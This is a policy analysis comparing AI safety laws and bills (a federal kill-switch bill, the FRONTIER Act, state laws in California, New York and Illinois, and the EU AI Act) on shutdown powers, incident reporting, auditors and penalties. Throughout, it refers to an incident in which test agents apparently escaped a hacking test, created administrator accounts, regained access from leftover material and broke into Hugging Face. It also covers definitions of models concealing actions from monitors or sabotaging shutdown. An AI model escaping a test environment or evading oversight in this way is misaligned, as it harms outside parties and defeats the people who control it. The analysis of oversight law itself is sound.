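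Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would need this ability before anything went wrong. The requirement might have made a difference at OpenAI, which took until July 29 to find the last running version of the prototype's family. The company was still developing company-wide tools for halting tests when it published its report in August. However, the bill does not make clear whether this requirement covers models that a company runs only internally.

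The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its shutdown ability only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
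- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

These thresholds are much lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act, and the last item requires no damage. But an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out this exclusion, which might well have covered the incident the sponsors cite.

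The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents reached a company that was not part of it. The bill slightly supports this argument because it defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym fit that description throughout. Congress could settle the point by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

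Another limit is that the power applies only after an incident has occurred. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in support of the bill, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), but the bill would probably not have authorized the June order against them. The government feared what people might do with a jailbreak, and neither model had escaped anyone's control.

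### Appeals and penalties

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, so the government could still act quickly. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Anthropic had no such defined route of appeal in June.

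Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The department could impose either penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for ignoring an emergency order would be about 14 times its daily revenue from the model.

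For the largest developers it might not be. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so it would lose more revenue from a complete shutdown than it would pay under the maximum fine. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, and a court order would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

### Copies, leftovers and customers

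A shutdown order, like Commerce's June letter, would not affect copies of a model that other people had downloaded or stolen. OpenAI could lock away its prototype because it held the weights. The bill counts a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights as loss of control, but an order to the developer would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

When it updates the definitions, Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make weights available, but that would not let anyone recall a downloaded file. Lieu answers that the urgent cases involve closed models. In August he told CNBC that advanced "closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). He is right about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and a shutdown duty is useful for those even if it does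 nothing about open models.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained high-level access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An order aimed only at the prototype would have left that material in place.

A shutdown can also do too much. If a hospital's scheduling software depends on a model that the government wants stopped, a complete shutdown would stop both the dangerous agent and the scheduling, and officials who foresaw that might hesitate to give the order. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider milder steps when it writes the rules, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk to critical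 infrastructure. These options make the power easier to use, but the bill does not require the hospital to have a working backup. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, its customers had a few hours at most to find a replacement.

Congress had not passed the bill as of early December, and it will lapse in early January if that does not change.

### California's earlier shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, two years earlier. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which included stopping the training. The duty covered modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies that other people held. It would also have applied to a large enough prototype, even if the developer never sold it.

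Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. LaCasse notes that the two AI safety bills Newsom signed in 2026 contain no kill-switch requirement.

### How fast a developer must report

The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days and require notice to Congress within 48 hours for the gravest incidents.

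If the seven days ran from discovery, OpenAI would have met the deadline in July, when it disclosed after two days. Anthropic, which took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police, would have missed it, assuming a false tip counted as an incident. The deadline would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. A duty to monitor what agents do on live websites would address that delay.

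A reporting rule could have helped more in the Hugging Face case if it had covered early warnings. A report seven days after the late-May observation would have reached the government more than a month before the break-in, and one prompted by the June 27 alert would have arrived a week before the break-in. Officials could then have asked why the tests were continuing. But a rule this broad would also produce many reports about minor misbehavior, and officials would have to recognize the few that mattered, which OpenAI's own specialists did not manage to do in June.

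Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a House Democrat and a House Republican announced in September, would have NIST develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and ban superintelligence.

### What the September accord leaves unenforceable

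For now, the main federal response to these incidents is the voluntary Accord of September 29, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH.

OpenAI already had something similar to two of the Accord's four layers. An internal group of safety leaders assessed its models and safeguards, and a committee of its foundation's board oversaw safety and security. Neither prevented the break-in. The outside auditor is the more significant addition, because an independent reviewer might have asked in early July why OpenAI had not halted testing for longer when agents had control of an internal service.

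But the companies hire their own auditors, and the Accord gives no agency the power to see an auditor's findings, order a test to stop or fine a company that ignores the advice. It also gives a company in Hugging Face's position no legal right to learn that another developer's agents were responsible for a break-in. Such a company would still depend on existing law and on the developer's willingness to tell it.

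Existing law puts some pressure on companies. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the break-in, though OpenAI says the case has no merit. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory would take a legal risk if it falsely claimed to follow the Accord, but probably not if it openly abandoned it.

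## Laws already enacted in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53, unlike the September Accord, is binding. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and large developers that ignore their own published safety rules now risk a penalty. New York and Illinois have since enacted very similar laws. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

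### The common design of the state laws

All three state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue from any source in the previous calendar year.

The details below come from the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

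| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue for it | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

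If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority in any of the three states.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

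Some of these duties apply before a model is released. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These laws could therefore cover a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, if its training passed the computing threshold.

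New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement identifying its owners and a contact person, and pays its share of the cost of administering the law. Neither statute gives officials grounds to reject a complete filing, so the requirement falls short of a license. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. None of the three state laws expressly empowers an agency to order a dangerous model off the market.

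Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers could afford to avoid all three states, so their laws may work much like a national rule unless Congress preempts them.

### Which incidents count

The reporting duty is narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. The three statutes list the same four kinds:

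- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

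California's legislators chose some of these limits deliberately. According to a State Assembly analysis, their changes to SB 53 included restricting certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last item on the list could cover it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not evasion of its own monitoring, so the exception for tests might not apply. But California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behavior revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could contest these points.

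If the incident did count, the difference between the deadlines would matter. Starting from OpenAI's discovery on July 5, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. The 72-hour deadline in New York's and Illinois's laws, which were not yet in effect, would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### The problem of thin frameworks

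SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics but does not prescribe any test, safeguard or acceptable level of risk. The firm in the earlier example could discuss every topic without mentioning its $50 million precaution.

Critics often cite the framework that xAI published in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. To judge the risk of losing control of a model, xAI relied mainly on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state things it doesn't believe when pressured by a user. xAI would release a model if its dishonesty rate on the test was below 50%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the framework dreadful. Lying under pressure has some bearing on whether people can trust a model, but it is a poor measure of whether the model would break out of a test environment. The limit was also lenient. Grok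 4.1, released that November, passed with a rate of 49% in one of its two modes.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard set by law rather than by developers. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. She signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

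Two provisions of New York's law still make a thin framework harder to defend. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could therefore press a developer for a fuller document, but it has no clear authority to insist on a safer model.

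### Public promises as enforceable duties

Supporters of the state laws answer that a published framework becomes a legal commitment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It credits these laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

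Unlike a voluntary promise, a large developer's framework is enforceable under SB 53. The attorney general can sue the developer for failing to follow it, or for making a materially false statement about its compliance, before anyone has suffered harm. If OpenAI's framework promised controls on internal testing that its staff did not apply in July, California could seek a penalty without proving that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

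Employees may be the state's best source of information about developers' broken promises. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Both states also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no such protections.

Compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer words its framework, as the best-known allegation under the law shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. OpenAI had classed the model's hacking ability as high, and its framework called for safeguards against misaligned behavior by models in that class. OpenAI said that it had complied, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it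 had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

SB 53 turned what would have been an argument about corporate hypocrisy into a claim that the company owed a penalty. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then benefited from the ambiguity. A judge could apply xAI's 50% limit, weak as it is, much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely. The law also allows a developer to weaken a promise, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons.

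California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish the first official account of incidents on January 1, 2027, and report annually after that. The reports will contain anonymized totals, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

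The penalties are small compared with what a developer might save. The firm in the earlier example is $30 million a year better off skipping the precaution. Suppose its framework promised the precaution and the state always discovered the omission. At the maximum penalties, California would have to prove 31 separate violations in a year to make skipping it unprofitable. New York would need 11 in the first year, since the first would cost $1 million and the other ten $3 million each. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a safeguard that was missing all year was one violation or many. According to the Assembly analysis, California's legislators had started from a maximum of $10 million.

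Bad publicity may worry a large developer more than a $1 million penalty would. A finding that it had lied about safety could also drive away customers or help someone suing it over an accident. These pressures are weakest for a company whose customers care little about safety.

In all three states, the civil penalties also apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that train frontier models must still publish a basic report on each release, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could miss a reporting deadline without owing any penalty under these statutes.

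### Auditors in Illinois and California

The attorney general needs a way to find out that a company has broken its promises. From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this requirement as a first for a US state AI law. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required outside assessment, but lawmakers removed it before the final texts, according to CSIS.

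The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, without copying it or taking notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit.

The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

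An audit of this kind would catch a company that never ran a test it had promised, but it would be much less useful against one that had promised a bad test. For example, an auditor working from xAI's 2025 framework could have confirmed that a model scored under 50% but would not have had to judge whether 50% was a sensible limit. The company also chooses its auditor each year, so the "evaluator shopping" that worries Anthropic remains possible despite the ban on success fees.

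California has started by setting rules for auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the state will designate as having expertise in AI risks. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one (chaptered text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but it must stay free of that company's control and report to the state every year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest.

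A companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. IVOs approved in California could also carry out the audits that Illinois requires. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so companies may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

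### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing, so the law can cover capable models that the threshold misses.

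Since August 2, 2025, the developer of such a model has had four main duties in addition to the paperwork that applies to general-purpose models more widely:

- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- It must assess systemic risks and mitigate them.
- It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
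- It must protect the model and the computers that run it with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty has no equivalent in the three state laws. California requires a large developer to explain how it mitigates risk and then do what it said, while the European Union requires it to mitigate the risk whatever its framework contains.

The requirement to "assess and mitigate" is too general for an engineer to follow, so the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific steps. It names four risks that developers must always examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (using a model to influence people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale). Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current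 US state law.

For each risk, a developer that has signed the Code defines measurable levels of danger and decides in advance which it will accept. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and applies safeguards. It must not release the model until the remaining risk is acceptable. For each model, the developer sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

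Under the Code, a developer that learns a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure has two days to report it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category would fit the Hugging Face break-in better than any category on the American list because it does not require an injury.

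OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other developers signed the whole Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must show the AI Office that it meets them by other means. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, agreeing to a more demanding process in Europe than SB 53 requires in California.

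### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it exercises them mainly through the AI Office.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied or if the Office suspects a systemic risk. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code. An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model the panel considers dangerous.

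The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk found in an evaluation. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If the developer proposes a solution during these discussions, the Commission can make it binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for withholding information or refusing access as well as for breaking the main duties. It can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it has to pay, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. This process is slower than the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, but the company learns what it is accused of.

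Later amendments kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the general-purpose rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk uses, such as AI for screening job applicants. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make them comply with the general-purpose rules.

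The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers so far. Its investigation of Grok's sexualized images, which began in January 2026, relied instead on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to complete a case. Still, no court has tested how much mitigation the AI Act requires, and developers do not yet know how strictly the AI Office will interpret it.

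### Disclosure compared with risk reduction

If the firm in the $50 million example published an honest framework that left out the precaution, an attorney general in California, New York or Illinois would have no obvious case, because the firm would have disclosed its rules and followed them. These states' laws would mainly help others, such as customers, journalists and legislators, notice the omission and put pressure on the firm.

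The AI Office could ask why the firm had not removed the risk when doing so would have cost half as much as the expected harm. If the answer was unconvincing, the Commission could require the precaution. A fine of 3% of turnover would exceed the firm's $30 million gain if its annual sales were above $1 billion. A company with €10 billion in sales could owe up to €300 million.

The EU's advantage depends on officials being able to judge the risk, and the developer may dispute their estimate. The Code lets developers propose their own levels of acceptable risk, so the AI Office has to know enough to reject a bad proposal. An American attorney general needs less scientific expertise to compare a company's conduct with its own written promises.

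European law is also weaker than the state laws on unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer preparing a model for release in Europe has to consider risks that arise during development, but the AI Office would probably have had no authority over the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53, by contrast, requires OpenAI's framework to cover internal use of its frontier models.

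## The FRONTIER Act: outside verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would combine two approaches already in force elsewhere. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as the laws in California, New York and Illinois do. It would also have someone outside the company judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, at least for the very largest developers, as the EU's AI Act does. This outside reviewer would normally be a federally licensed private organization, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. The bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee in early December 2026, and one of its two lead sponsors was rewriting it.

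### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The US House of Representatives text of July 2026 sets the bar at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model must materially contribute to that harm by doing one of the following:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
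- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each in unconnected thefts, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price also does not count as property damage.

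The bill's exclusion for publicly available information does not cover information from other general-purpose AI models, so a developer could not rely on it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The company might still argue that help from any public chatbot is "publicly available", and the bill does not clearly settle this.

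### Three tiers of developers

The duties grow with a developer's size. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
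| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; normally send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months; register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

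A developer enters a higher tier only if it and its affiliates together meet both money tests. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier. It would still owe a penalty if it failed to report an incident, which it would not under the state laws.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. California has no comparable power over a company that covers every required topic in its framework but promises almost nothing. It is unclear how strict the federal minimum could be, since the bill mostly requires developers to describe how they manage risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

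The penalties are much larger than California's because they grow daily. A violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as another violation. If the firm in the earlier example had promised to take the $50 million precaution but didn't, the maximum fine would exceed its $30 million annual gain on the 31st day. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive developers' reports.

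The 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's and Illinois's, but it would cover more incidents, because a loss of control would count even if it injured no one. If the model was large enough, OpenAI might have had to report what it discovered on July 5 before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the 72 hours had started.

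### How verifiers would get and lose their licenses

The verifiers are called independent verification organizations (IVOs), as in California's SB 813. There, hiring an IVO is optional for developers, but the federal bill would require every very large developer to have one.

An organization seeking a license would send the Under Secretary a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would address deficiencies, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

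Once hired, the verifier could see a developer's unredacted records and systems and talk to its staff. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw it. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it. Its work would also cover models that a company used only internally, which matters after the Hugging Face break-in.

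The bill does not directly specify who pays the verifiers, but developers presumably would, since they must "retain" them. The yearly compliance auditors may not take a fee that depends on their results, but the section on verifiers has no such ban. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of verifiers' funding sources, and could add a similar ban.

Bullock argues that when AI companies pay their own auditors, as they will in Illinois, the auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks a federal agency with broad power to write rules could prevent this and that a state government probably could not. The problem may be worse for verifiers than for ordinary auditors, because only a handful of companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years. Losing one of them would cost a verifier a large part of its income, and the bill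 itself does not stop a developer from switching verifiers.

But the threat of losing their licenses would discourage verifiers from being lenient. The Under Secretary's rules would have to require revocation if a verifier misled officials about its plan, departed from it in a way that impaired its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. That exception would give verifiers a strong reason to record problems. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, so officials could discover leniency before a disaster.

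Lawsuits would add very little pressure on verifiers to be careful. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations would want to assess a model that might contribute to a pandemic, and no insurer could cover the full loss. But the immunity also protects careless verifiers, so holding them accountable would depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

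Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. That market does not exist yet, and very large developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work. Even if officials met the 180-day deadline for the rules and licensed a verifier the same day, the requirement would take effect about a year and a half after enactment. An administration that disliked the idea could take much longer to issue the rules and license a verifier.

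### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

A verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

There is good reason to count benefits, because people lose out when a company holds back a useful model. A model that helps scientists develop vaccines, for example, may be worth having even if it carries a small risk. But the bill compares total benefits with total risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it lacks a cheap safeguard.

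In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution would remove an expected harm of $100 million a year. Suppose the model's expected benefits are $3 billion a year. Because that is thirty times the expected harm, the model passes without the precaution, even though the precaution would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. A better test would also cover whether any further safeguard was worth its cost.

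For the worst disasters, the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a model has $5 billion in expected annual benefits but might help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected annual harm is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 1,000, the harm is $10 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

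The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. If verifiers may include the developer's own profits as a benefit, money that goes to shareholders could offset a danger to the public.

### What happens after a bad assessment

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft was 269 pages long and put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors would have checked these developers every six months, and CAISI would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act gives the oversight role to the new Under Secretary instead and does not set aside a specific sum for the office.

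Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but he saw a gap in its auditing section. The draft would have let CAISI penalize a company for not hiring an auditor or for refusing access. It was unclear what would happen to a company that hired an auditor, granted access and then ignored a terrible report.

The bill as introduced gives officials and the public more information, but it does not fully close the gap. After receiving an assessment, a developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

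But the bill does not expressly require a developer to carry out a recommendation. A developer can meet its duty to reply by truthfully saying that it plans to do nothing. The penalties apply to a company that fails to retain a verifier, denies access, skips a reporting step or misrepresents what it has done.

The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could let officials order a developer to act. This is the best argument that the bill fixes the problem. However, the line appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and the penalty clause lists breaches of the statute, not of the rules. Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into such language. It would be much safer to add a sentence requiring developers to fix what a verifier finds or justify another remedy to the Under Secretary.

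A developer that ignored a bad report could still face government action in two situations. If the verifier found that a large developer had broken its own published framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the violation. If the danger was imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model. If a company had a weak framework and its model's risks outweighed the benefits, but the danger was not imminent, the company would face mainly bad publicity.

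### Trade secrets and whistleblowers

Industry can object that full access would show an outside verifier's staff how a company trains and protects its models, and that the same people might assess a competitor the following year. A leak could cost the company far more than a fine would, and it might help an attacker if it revealed the company's safeguards.

The bill would let verifiers see everything but restrict what information could leave the company. A developer could impose confidentiality and security rules on a verifier if it tailored them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to report any limit that affected its work. Companies could remove trade secrets and security details from published reports but would have to describe what they removed and why. An official who thought a company had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the cuts. The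 assessments would also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government records.

This is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves the consequences of a leak to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules could, for example, bar a verifier's staff from moving straight to assessing a rival.

The bill does less for employees, who may know about a problem before any verifier does. The draft had a title on whistleblowers, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, notes that none of it survived. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill doesn't protect an employee whose employer finds out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the gap when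 it says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations.

Bullock considered even the draft's protection narrow because it covered only people who reported violations of federal law. A model can be dangerous even if its developer breaks no law, for example when a company fully complies with a bad framework.

### One model through an emergency order

Suppose a very large developer is selling a model when the developer's verifier finds that a jailbreak posted online makes the model give detailed, previously unavailable help with spreading a pathogen. The table shows how the case could proceed if both sides used most of the time the bill allows.

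| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| March 4 | Its 72-hour deadline for referring the case to the Secretary of Commerce expires |
| March 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| March 15 | The developer asks for an expedited hearing on the last permitted day |
| April 14 | The Secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and ruling on it |
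| April 17 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can challenge it in court |
| April 19 | The 45-day limit on the provisional order, had there been no final one |
| July 16 | The 90-day final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

Before serving the provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. In this case the jailbreak is already public, so the Secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing. The developer would get its chance to fix the problem soon afterward.

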